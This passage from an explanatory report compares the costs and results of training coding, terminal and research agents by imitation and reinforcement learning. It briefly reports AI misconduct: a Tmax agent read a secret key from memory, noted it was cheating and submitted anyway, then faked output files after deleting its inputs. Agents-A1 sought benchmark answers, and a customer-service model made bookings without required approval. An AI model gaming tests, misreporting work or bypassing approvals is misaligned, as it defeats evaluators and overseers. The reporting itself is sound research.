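Data that works for one base model can fail with another. SWE-smith's trajectories, for example, worked well with Qwen2.5-32B but raised Qwen3-32B's score by barely a point. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's developers had unintentionally tuned their method to the older model. The newer model also trained on fewer examples (4,776 compared with 6,402), which may explain some of the difference. A team buying trajectories at $0.52 each can reduce the risk by training on a few hundred before ordering thousands. SERA's own data may have the same weakness, since its developers tested it only on Qwen3 models.

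The student also learns habits specific to the scaffold used to record the runs. SERA was trained on runs from SWE-agent, where the last step is to call a tool named "submit". In Claude Code, it sometimes calls this tool after finishing its edits, though Claude Code has no such tool. Small differences in spacing or in the format of a directory listing can also make it repeatedly check an edit that it has already made correctly. The team's software for running SERA in Claude Code therefore has to translate between the two sets of tools. Together AI expects similar trouble because all CoderForge trajectories come from one scaffold with one set of tools. These trajectories also contain no user messages after the first, so the student never learns to handle a correction partway through a task.

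Training on short texts limits what an agent can do with a longer context. SERA's training texts were no longer than 32,768 tokens. Extending the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens at test time raised its score by 4.7 points, compared with 9.1 for Devstral-Small-2, which had trained on longer texts. At 64,000 tokens, the teacher also overtook the specialised models, beating the Django model by 58.6% to 56.6% and the Sympy model by 56.0% to 48.0%. Training on longer texts would probably help, but it would cost more.

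The teacher's own ability is the hardest limit to remove. GLM-4.5-Air scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified at 32,000 tokens, and its best general student scored 46.6%. GLM-4.6 scored 60.8%, about ten points higher, but its student scored 49.5%, only about three points higher than GLM-4.5-Air's. GLM-4.6 also cost about three times as much to run, and with small amounts of data its students did no better than GLM-4.5-Air's. A student that specialised in one project matched its teacher, but Shen and colleagues think any lead over the teacher would be small. They conclude that when no stronger teacher is available, further progress may require reinforcement learning.

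## Reinforcement learning for coding and terminal agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. For models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, published runs have cost roughly $4,000 to $25,000 in GPU time at late 2026 prices. RL also takes much more engineering than imitation. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) fine-tuned a coding agent on 8,209 successful trajectories but put off RL, calling it an "engineering-intensive task".

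### One training step

A typical example is DeepSWE, a coding agent from Together AI and Agentica, the research group behind DeepScaleR. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how they trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 repair tasks from the free R2E-Gym collection. Each of the 200 training steps went roughly like this:

1. The program picks 64 tasks and starts eight fresh containers for each, 512 in total.
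2. The model attempts each task eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program runs a selection of the project's tests on each patch. A patch that passes them all within five minutes earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.
4. The program compares the eight rewards for each task and gives every attempt an advantage. This number is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
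5. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. As in fine-tuning, the tools' output doesn't count.
6. The GPUs that generate rollouts load the new parameters, and the next step begins.

As with the maths models, the basic formula for an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, but the rollouts cost just as much. DeepSWE's GPUs cost about 25 cents per rollout at $2.74 an hour, so each such group wastes nearly $2.

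If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, a group of G attempts is useless with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of solving the task in one attempt | Groups of 8 wasted | Groups of 32 wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

RL is therefore cheapest on tasks that the model solves some of the time, and a weak model may find few of those.

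Even a useful group of rollouts provides little information. A rollout can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it gets a single reward, and every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. When an attempt succeeds, training makes its wrong turns more likely along with its good decisions, and these errors cancel out only over many rollouts. Imitation learning, by contrast, gives the model a target for every token.

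Most teams adjust the basic method. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the model's download page, lists seven changes. One removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. It doubles each advantage when half the attempts succeed and triples each one when only one in eight does.

### What four projects paid

Three other teams have published comparable work. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, trained the same base model as DeepSWE more cheaply. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an older and larger model at the cloud company Nebius. Ivison and colleagues trained the Tmax models for command-line work. The table prices every GPU at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 index for H100s, which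 is probably too low for Nebius's H200s:

| Agent | Base model | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 64 H100s for six days | 9,180 | $25,200 | 23.0% → 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| SkyRL-Agent | Qwen3-32B | H100s | 4,601 | $12,600 | 24.4% → 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Nebius | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 128 H200s | not stated | $8,400 per day | 11.4% → 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified |
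| Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | eight H100 machines for one to two days | 1,500–3,100 (with eight GPUs each) | $4,200–$8,400 | 20.5% → 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |

DeepSWE solved 42.2% of issues in a single attempt. Its best-known score, 59%, took 16 attempts at each issue. One model judged the finished patches, another wrote extra tests for them, and the scaffold submitted the patch that came out best. With eight attempts the score was 57.9%, so doubling the number of attempts to 16 added only about one point. The user has to pay for the extra attempts on every task.

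The final run was also only part of DeepSWE's cost. Together AI reports that the team first made four versions of Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning it on trajectories from Claude models, then tried RL on each. None had improved after 100 steps. If each RL run stopped there and cost as much per step as the final run, the four together cost about $50,000, twice as much as the final run. The team also tried RL on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, and RL with the model's reasoning switched off, but saw little improvement. These parallel experiments started thousands of containers at once and crashed Docker, the program that ran them, so the team moved the containers to a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores. The GPU-hours don't include this CPU use.

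Cao and colleagues trained on the same 4,500 tasks as DeepSWE in about half the GPU time. Most of the saving came from stopping after 125 steps instead of 200. The rest came from shorter steps, which took about 37 GPU-hours each, compared with 46 for DeepSWE. If they trained on the same 16 H100s on which they measured GPU use, the run lasted about 12 days.

The researchers could stop early largely because they gave the model better tools. With only a command line, the model left about 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch unsolved, so most of each step would have been wasted. It tended to page through whole files instead of searching them. The researchers added a search tool that uses the structure of code and suggests what to look for next, and they had the scaffold give hints when a command failed or the agent was running out of steps. The model still scored 39.4% on the final test, where it didn't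 have the search tool.

DeepSWE scored 36.4% in the same plain scaffold, six points below its published score. It had been trained with a different scaffold, and the published score came from a test that allowed 64,000 tokens of context instead of 40,000. The two agents are probably about equally good. Neither score is strong evidence of ability at other kinds of work, since the SkyRL agent solved only two more of 80 command-line tasks than its base model and gained just over one point on benchmarks of web navigation and search.

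The Nebius model started lower, solving only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and it often wrote commands in a form that the scaffold couldn't read. Golubev and colleagues had it attempt 7,249 tasks ten times each and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 successful attempts, which raised the score to 20.5% without a teacher model. A first stage of RL, with up to 40 turns per attempt, raised it to 35.7%. For the second stage, they removed the tasks that the model had never solved and those it usually solved, leaving 2,028. They also doubled the turn limit and the context length, and the score rose to 39.0%.

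The gain is unlikely to come from remembered answers, because the model also improved on two sets of newer tasks that it hadn't trained on. Its scores on these rose from about 14.5% and 14.6% to 22.5% and 21.0% after fine-tuning on its own successes, then to 36.5% and 31.2% after the first stage of RL. The second stage, which used longer and more expensive attempts, made no clear difference on these tasks, with final scores of 35.0% and 31.7%.

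Golubev and colleagues don't give the running time, but they report more than 100 rounds of RL, with 3,000 rollouts per round in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. If each rollout took as much GPU time per parameter as DeepSWE's, RL used between 20,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $55,000 to $165,000. The estimate is very rough because the two projects used different hardware and their rollouts differed in length.

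### Tmax and the importance of the base model

Tmax is useful for comparing base models, because Ivison and colleagues trained four sizes on the same 13,565 tasks with the same settings. They tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of about 100 tasks:

| Base model | Lite, before | Lite, after | Version 2.1, before | Version 2.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
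| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6% | 54.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2% | 77.4% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The middle two gained about nine points each on version 2.1. The largest gained 0.3, well within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think Qwen3.6 was already so good at this work that there was less left to teach it. It may also have needed harder tasks.

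The training carried over to other tasks far better than SkyRL-Agent's did. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, although it was trained on general command-line tasks. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the terminal for geometry.

Even before this training, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than DeepSWE, which has more than three times as many parameters and had received $25,200 of RL training. The two models were tested with different scaffolds, and Qwen3.5-9B may have been trained on more of the benchmark's answers. Still, waiting for the next generation of small models would probably have helped a team more than RL training helped DeepSWE's developers.

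The choice of tasks matters almost as much. Ivison and colleagues repeated the 9-billion-parameter run with 12 other task collections, and scores on version 2.1 ranged from 15.9% to 28.8%. Training on the worst collection lowered the model's score by nearly five points, so a team can spend thousands of dollars on RL and end up with a worse agent.

A light check of the trained model's Terminal-Bench runs also found two clear cases of shortcuts. In one, the agent had to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but a training task with weaker tests might have rewarded them.

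### Models too weak to learn from their own attempts

Small models from before 2026 gained much less from RL. Shen and colleagues list two agents built from Qwen3-8B and tested on SWE-bench Verified. SkyRL's agent, trained with RL, scored 9.4%, while SERA's, trained by imitation, scored 31.7%.

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect. Ordinary RL on 8,000 repair tasks raised Qwen3-8B from 5.0% to 6.2% and Klear-AgentForge-8B, which its developers had already fine-tuned for agentic coding, from 26.6% to 28.0%. These gains amount to six or seven of the benchmark's 500 tasks, about as much as scores usually vary between repeated runs. The researchers then added a second exercise, in which the model saw two nearly identical trajectories and had to choose the one that supported a given patch. With this addition, the two models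 reached 7.0% and 30.2%.

A short run at this size needs only one machine. A model with 8 billion parameters takes a quarter as much computation per token as one with 32 billion, so at DeepSWE's rate, eight H100s could generate and learn from about 13,000 rollouts in 36 hours. The run would use 288 GPU-hours and cost about $790 at $2.74 an hour. But those rollouts would be enough for only 25 steps of DeepSWE's size, and a model that solves 5% of its tasks would waste about two-thirds of the rollouts or more because it would produce too few successes to learn from.

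Training a model to imitate another model's trajectories before RL can help. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 16,500 trajectories from a larger Qwen model, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 5.0% to 9.1%. RL then raised it to 17.8%. Imitation before RL doesn't always work, as DeepSWE's failed experiments with Claude's trajectories show.

### Idle GPUs, long rollouts and collapses

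A rollout uses cheap CPUs to start the container, expensive GPUs to run the model, and CPUs again to run the tests. A simple program limits how many rollouts are open at once and starts a new one only when another has finished all three stages, so the GPUs are often idle while containers start and tests run. Cao and colleagues gave each stage its own queue, so that new containers were ready as soon as the GPUs had room. This kept the GPUs about 90% busy and made generation 1.55 times as fast. Without it, their run might have taken up to 2,500 more GPU-hours, at a cost of $6,900.

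The slowest rollout causes another delay. At Nebius, training waited until every rollout in the round had finished and been tested, so one long attempt could hold up 128 GPUs. One remedy is to make the rollouts more alike. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained mostly on one kind of task at a time, and they report that this saves a lot of computing because the answers then take similar amounts of time to generate and test.

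Ivison and colleagues avoided waiting altogether by having six of their eight machines generate rollouts continuously while the other two updated the model. The drawback is that some rollouts come from a version of the model that is a few steps old. Golubev and colleagues accepted the waiting to rule out such problems.

Even without idle time, a large part of Tmax's budget went to rollouts that taught the model nothing. Each step needed eight tasks with mixed results, but the model failed all 32 attempts on about 40% of tasks. Filling a step therefore took about 13 tasks, or some 430 rollouts instead of 256. The high rate of complete failure suggests that many tasks were nearly or entirely impossible for the model.

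Rollouts also tend to get longer as the agent improves. The SkyRL agent averaged 18 turns at the beginning of training and 25 at the end, because it learned to search more before editing. A budget based on the first few training steps will therefore be too low.

Developers disagree about what to do with attempts that run out of time, turns or context. Together AI left them out of the training updates. An agent sometimes makes the right repair early but keeps editing other files until it reaches the limit, and rewarding that attempt teaches it to keep making unnecessary edits. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, leaving such attempts out prevented or delayed a collapse in performance. Golubev and colleagues found that leaving them out can backfire. In their experiments, the longest attempts were often ones in which the agent kept repeating itself, and a model that is never penalised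 for this may do it more. They kept the long attempts but reduced their reward. With a limit of 40 turns, a correct patch after 25 turns earned 0.5 instead of 1.

RL can also fail for reasons that are hard to find. Most teams use one program to generate rollouts and another to train, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same word. Training uses those probabilities to determine how much to change the model. Halfway through the Nebius project, an update to the generating program switched on filters that removed unlikely words. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered once the team turned the filters off.

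Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. They fixed their sandboxes, calculated the model's last layer with more precise numbers so that the two programs' results matched more closely, and raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32. After a collapse, the team can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But if a 500-step run collapses at step 300, the last 40% of the money spent on it is wasted.

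### Is imitation 26 times cheaper?

Shen and colleagues claim that SERA reaches SkyRL-Agent's score of 39.4% at one twenty-sixth of the cost. They price SkyRL-Agent's 4,601 GPU-hours at $2 each, which comes to $9,202, and divide by $352. The $352 is an estimate from a curve fitted to SERA's own results. The nearest models they trained scored 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560, each averaged over three runs. The $560 model, which clearly matched SkyRL-Agent's score, cost about one-sixteenth as much as SkyRL-Agent.

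The comparison can be made in several other ways:

| Imitation | RL | Cost of RL divided by cost of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| SERA, 39.4% for $352 (fitted curve) | SkyRL-Agent, 39.4% for $9,202 | 26 |
| SERA, 39.7% for $560 (measured) | SkyRL-Agent, 39.4% for $9,202 | 16 |
| The same, with both of SERA's attempts, $950 | SkyRL-Agent, 39.4% for $9,202 | 10 |
| SERA, 44.0% for $1,382 | DeepSWE, 42.2% for $18,360 | 13 |
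| SWE-smith data from Claude, 38% for $2,600 | SkyRL-Agent, 39.4% for $9,202 | 3.5 |

The third row may overstate the cost of using SERA. Models trained only on its first attempts did about as well as those trained on second attempts, so a team could save money by skipping the second. The last row is the only one in which the same researchers tested both agents in the same scaffold. It uses an expensive closed teacher, and its price covers about 5,000 trajectories at $0.52 each but excludes failed attempts. The imitation model in that row also started from an older base model. Imitation comes out ahead in every row, but 26 is the most favourable of the five figures.

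Labour probably widens the gap, since SkyRL-Agent has fifteen authors and SERA has five. If each of the fifteen worked on the project for just one month at the $10,000 a month assumed earlier, their time cost $150,000, about 12 times the GPU bill at current prices.

None of the ratios includes the cost of making the teacher. SERA learned from GLM-4.5-Air, which z.ai had already trained and published. A team choosing a method today can ignore that cost because the download is free, but the ratios then compare the cost of copying an ability with the cost of developing it. Without a good published teacher, SERA's method would have had nothing to copy, while DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent could still have trained Qwen3-32B on a collection of tasks.

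In principle, RL can also train a model to outperform any available teacher, but these runs on Qwen3-32B did not. Trained by imitation, the same base model reached 49.5% with SERA and 59.4% with CoderForge, although CoderForge's data alone cost about five times as much as DeepSWE's final run.

Imitation helps less as base models improve. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mixture of 327,000 trajectories, including 47,000 from SERA. Qwen3-8B improved from 7.3% to 16.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. They suspect that much of the data came from teacher models too weak to help it. A smaller set of trajectories from Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, also lowered its score, to 35.5%. RL, however, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 16 points in a later version of the scaffold.

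Tmax's main recipe still relied on two stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro to write the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol to repair them. To see how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write, check and repair 3,100 tasks by itself and then trained it on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 27.3%, about three-quarters of the gain it made with the stronger models' tasks.

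## Search agents, web agents and hobbyist projects

A coding agent needs a container and tests for every task. Many other agents have narrower jobs, such as writing research reports, operating a website or answering questions about email, and some need only a search engine and a way to open the results. Published training runs for these narrower agents have cost between $24 and about $74,000.

### Two research agents, $74,000 and $1,700

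A deep research agent answers an open question by searching, reading and writing a long report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) built one from Qwen3-8B. They first spent 136 H100-hours fine-tuning it on 16,000 trajectories, mostly from GPT-5, and then used RL on about 9,000 questions. The final RL run took 27,000 H100-hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs. At $2.74 an hour, that run costs $74,000, excluding the cost of GPT-5's trajectories and of the two OpenAI models that wrote and applied the grading criteria.

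*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from the same model and cost about $1,700. That covers $180 for commercial models to prepare the data, 3 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 750 A100-hours of RL. The paper estimates that DR Tulu cost at least $30,000, but that figure is for a version saved after 1,900 steps and 9,700 GPU-hours, well before the end of the final run.

Both teams tested their agents on SQAv2 (questions about scientific literature), ResearchQA (academic questions from many fields) and DeepResearch Bench (general research reports). The table prices H100s at $2.74 an hour and A100s at $2, roughly what Zhu and colleagues seem to have assumed:

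| Version | RL GPU-hours | RL cost | SQAv2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | – | – | 57.2 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 40.6 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned only | – | – | 72.3 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 6,000 | $16,400 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 41.8 | 66.5 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 9,700 | $26,600 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 68.2 |
| DR Tulu, final | 27,000 | $74,000 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 |
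| DeepRubric, fine-tuned only | – | – | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 750 | $1,500 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepRubric, twice the data and steps | about 1,500 | $3,000 | 86.3 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 69.4 |

The $1,700 agent matches the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu and trails the final version by 1.5 points. Doubling DeepRubric's data and steps narrows that gap to 0.4 points and brings the total cost to perhaps $3,400. A 0.4-point difference means little, because the two teams' scores for what appears to be the same 1,000-step version of DR Tulu differ by more than a point.

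Better training data accounts for only part of the saving. Zhu and colleagues used about one-thirteenth of the GPU-hours of the 1,900-step version. They needed 6.8 times fewer rollouts (71,680 instead of 486,400), and each rollout took about half as much GPU time (38 seconds instead of 72), even though an A100 is slower than an H100. During training, their agent searched local copies of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, so it never had to wait for a website and there were no search fees. Any team could use local copies in this way without changing the reward.

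### Writing the criteria before the question

A program can't check a research report against a stored answer, so both teams had a language model grade it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. If criterion k has weight wₖ and the report earns a score sₖ between 0 and 1 on it, the reward is

rubric reward = Σ wₖsₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

In DeepRubric this makes up half of the total reward. The rest depends on citations, format and the use of search tools.

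The usual way to get a rubric is to show a model the question and ask it what a good answer should contain. The resulting rubric may leave out important points or require information that the agent has no way of finding. The agent learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt fails, just as it learns nothing from a coding task that every attempt fails.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by changing the rubric during training. At each step, a model compared several reports on the same question and wrote new criteria for their strengths and faults, and the program kept the criteria that best separated the reports. For example, the model could add a penalty for copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. The changing criteria improved the average by up to two points over fixed ones, but the model had to keep writing new criteria throughout training.

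Zhu and colleagues instead worked backwards from the evidence:

1. A program picks a topic, and a model splits it into smaller and smaller questions, searching for documents that answer each one. This produces a tree with about 39 end points.
2. The model selects around five of these and writes one research question that covers them, along with about seven criteria based on the documents.
3. A second model checks that question, criteria and evidence fit together. It revised 91.5% of the 9,838 examples and threw out 7.9%.

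Every factual criterion therefore matches something that the question asks for and the agent can find. To test the rubrics directly, the researchers changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports and graded both versions. The original did not score higher in 46 cases under the new rubrics, compared with 99 under rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results. After 75 training steps on the same questions, agents trained with the new rubrics scored 67.1 on average, compared with 63.3 and 64.8 for those trained with the two conventional kinds.

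DeepRubric was already slightly ahead before RL began, after fine-tuning on only 200 trajectories from GPT-5.1, so the rubrics can't explain the whole difference in rollouts.

### What the three benchmarks measure

SQAv2 rewards citations heavily. Its overall score is the average of four parts, two of which concern citations:

| Agent | Criteria met | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
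|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric | 86.4 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 | 46.5 |
| Search-R1 | 9.7 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.2 |

Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba, is slightly ahead of DeepRubric on both measures of content. It seems to be 40 points behind the two smaller agents because it doesn't cite sources in its reports. That matters to a reader who has to check a report, but it is much easier to teach an agent to cite sources than to do research.

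Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with RL on short factual questions, is weak at this work. It averaged 14.9 points across these three benchmarks and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. An untrained Qwen3-8B that was simply given search results averaged 36.5. Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model, which probably explains some of the gap, but training an agent to find a name or a date evidently doesn't teach it to write a report.

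The benchmarks are also small. Zhu and colleagues used 100, 200 and 50 questions, and language models graded all the answers. These graders were different from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned to score well with one particular grader. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human judges preferred DeepRubric 12 times and the DR Tulu version 8 times, with 10 ties, which is consistent with the two being equally good.

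The DeepRubric paper reports no HealthBench results, so it is unknown whether the cheaper agent matches DR Tulu on medicine. Zhu and colleagues warn that training on Wikipedia and scientific papers may not prepare an agent for clinical or legal research.

### Glasseek and the search for a single fact

BrowseComp instead tests whether an agent can find short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A single attempt can take hundreds of searches and page visits. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for this. Fine-tuning took 240 GPU-hours and raised its score from 18.3% to 55.5%. RL took another 1,536 GPU-hours and raised it to 61.6%. If the GPUs were H100s at $2.74 an hour, the first 37 points cost about $660 and the last six about $4,200. The GPU-hours don't include building the training data, which required language models to invent questions, check that each had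 only one answer and solve them.

RL was expensive because the rollouts were long. The run had 12,800 rollouts, and each used about seven minutes of GPU time, six times as much as a DR Tulu rollout. The conversation often outgrew the model's context, so the model wrote a summary and continued from it. This splits a rollout into pieces, and if training averages over each piece separately, tokens in short pieces get too much weight. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the short piece has nine times the influence of a token in the long one. Pang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each piece's advantage by that piece's share of the rollout's length.

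Without the correction, RL lowered the BrowseComp score, by 8.5 points for ordinary RL with no summaries and by 0.5 points for RL with summaries. If each of these two comparison runs cost as much as the successful one, together they added about $8,400 to the project.

An agent with web access can look up the answers to a search benchmark, a problem that coding benchmarks mostly avoid. Pang and colleagues checked the records of several leading open agents and found that one, Agents-A1, had tried to reach benchmark material in 11.2% of its attempts. Its score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% when they blocked those pages. They tested their own agent with those pages blocked.

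The Glasseek abstract overstates the results when it claims that the agent beats leading closed models on almost every benchmark. In the paper's own results, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both about a year old, are ahead on BrowseComp, with 65.8% and 67.8%. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.4%. Glasseek does show that about $5,000 of training can bring a 9-billion-parameter model within a few points of the best closed models of a year earlier on a difficult kind of search.

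### Cheap runs that barely helped

The least expensive runs in this section are the four that Zhao and colleagues made as comparisons for StepLearn, their method of collecting written advice. Each trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on simulated websites (WebArena-Lite) or household tasks (ALFWorld). This table sets the success rates beside the costs given earlier:

| Method | Web tasks | Training cost | Household tasks | Training cost |
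|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0% | – | 66.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.9% | $59.60 | 58.5% | $24.40 |
| TTRL (learning from its own attempts) | 37.9% | $76.00 | 73.5% | $108.00 |
| Untrained, with a record of past attempts | 43.2% | – | 76.4% | – |
| Untrained, with written advice | 57.8% | – | 88.1% | – |

Showing the untrained model a record of its earlier attempts worked better than either kind of training. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the methods in the last two rows gave the model five tries at each task and let it use what it had learned on the earlier ones. But with written advice, the model solved 54.8% of the web tasks and 86.6% of the household tasks on its first try.

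Fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at household tasks, although the test settings differed somewhat. The likely reason is that its training data consisted of its own first attempts, including failures, so it had no better examples to learn from.

The web runs were cheap partly because the simulated websites are free. A company that wants its agent to work on particular commercial sites may have to buy simulated copies at about $20,000 each. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent, which comes to millions of dollars before the cost of any training.

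A short RL run can work well when there is a clear way to check the result. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, Microsoft, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on customer-service tasks and based the reward on the records the agent left in the company's systems. In one test, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, a change that requires a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 training steps on other tasks, it never did. Out of 507 tasks, the number it got right in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. That standard is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task has only a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

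### Hobbyists and small firms

The best-known example from a startup is ART-E, an OpenPipe email assistant that answers questions about a user's mail. InfoCaptor's *How to Train Your Agent*, a summary of a talk about ART-E, lists tools for searching the mailbox and reading a message. Corbitt (2025), in *How to Train Your Agent*, reported that OpenPipe trained it from Qwen 2.5 14B with RL for about $80 of GPU time and one week of an engineer's work. It answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models available.

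The engineer cost far more than the GPUs. At the $10,000 a month assumed earlier, a week's work costs about $2,300, so the whole project cost roughly $2,400. o3 cost $55 per thousand searches, so training a replacement would pay for itself after about 43,000 searches, or somewhat more once the cost of running ART-E is included. Replacing o4-mini, at $8 per thousand, would take about 300,000 searches to pay off. An individual with one mailbox would never recover the money, but a company selling an email product could do so quickly. ART-E's score doesn't measure its ability at other work, and its two tools only let it find and read mail.

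oaoage's *TRL* (2026) describes an even narrower project, a Hugging Face tutorial in which four copies of Qwen3-0.6B each hold a number from 1 to 99 and have to exchange messages until one of them submits the full list in order. Five hours of training on two H200s cost about $50 and raised their success rate from 6.6% to 82.3%. A one-line program can sort four numbers perfectly, so the project is useful mainly as a cheap way to learn how to train several agents together.

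Dan Austin never trained his terminal agent, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that hobbyists can train strong agents. *Terminal-Bench-RL*, which he posted as Danau5tin (2025), describes software for training coding agents on up to 32 H100s. He called this about $1 million "worth of compute", apparently meaning the value of the machines. His agent reached 19th place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard using an unmodified Qwen3-32B, and he wrote that training it would be too expensive. A reader in the discussion of *Terminal-Bench-RL* pointed out that the agent's score of 13.75% came entirely from the prompt and tools. Outside the terminal, its abilities are those of the unmodified model. His later project, *ai-trains-ai*, uses RL to train an agent that trains other agents with RL.

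Some small companies are aiming at broader work. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) presents a model for finance, law, consulting and operations, trained with RL from the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash. On the company's own tests, the model scored within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. Training raised scores on six benchmarks by 4.1 points on average and shortened the model's output by 6.5%, so most of the ability and most of the low price probably come from the base model.

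### Why a narrow agent can keep up with a frontier model

A narrow agent needs to learn only a few habits and can be trained on them thousands of times, while a frontier model has to handle almost any request. An email agent, for example, needs to pick good search terms, try again when a search finds nothing, and stop once it has the answer. Qwen 2.5 14B could presumably already do each of these some of the time, and RL works best in that situation. The frontier model is given only a prompt and has not been trained on that particular mailbox or grading method. Tongyi DeepResearch's missing citations show how much a habit can affect a score, even when the underlying work is good.

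Search also makes up for small models' greatest weakness, their lack of knowledge. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching, while agents built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. A small model that searches well can look up much of what it doesn't know, but search makes up less easily for poor judgement. When Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert questions about genetic diseases, it supported its claims about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did with search, but those models recovered more of the correct facts.

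Narrow training carries over to tasks that use the same habits. DR Tulu's RL stage used only questions that call for long answers, yet the model's average on short factual questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Glasseek's training raised its score on GAIA, a test of general research, from 60.2% to 75.7%. These are all search tasks, however. The training doesn't reward the agent for repairing code or using a spreadsheet, so there is little reason to expect it to improve at either. The SkyRL coding agent's training likewise raised its web search score by barely a point.

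The saving grows with use. DR Tulu costs about $0.0018 per question to run, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's Deep Research, so it would recover the $74,000 cost of its training run after about 41,000 questions. But the saving applies only to research reports. A user who also wants an agent to repair code and arrange meetings must train one for each job, start from a stronger base model, or pay for a general agent.

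## Companies that retrain the largest open models

Cursor and Cognition, two companies that sell coding tools, have retrained open-weight models with a trillion parameters or more. Neither publishes what it spent, but Cursor has disclosed the size of its own training relative to its base model's, which allows a rough estimate of tens of millions of dollars per model.

### How Cursor made Composer 2

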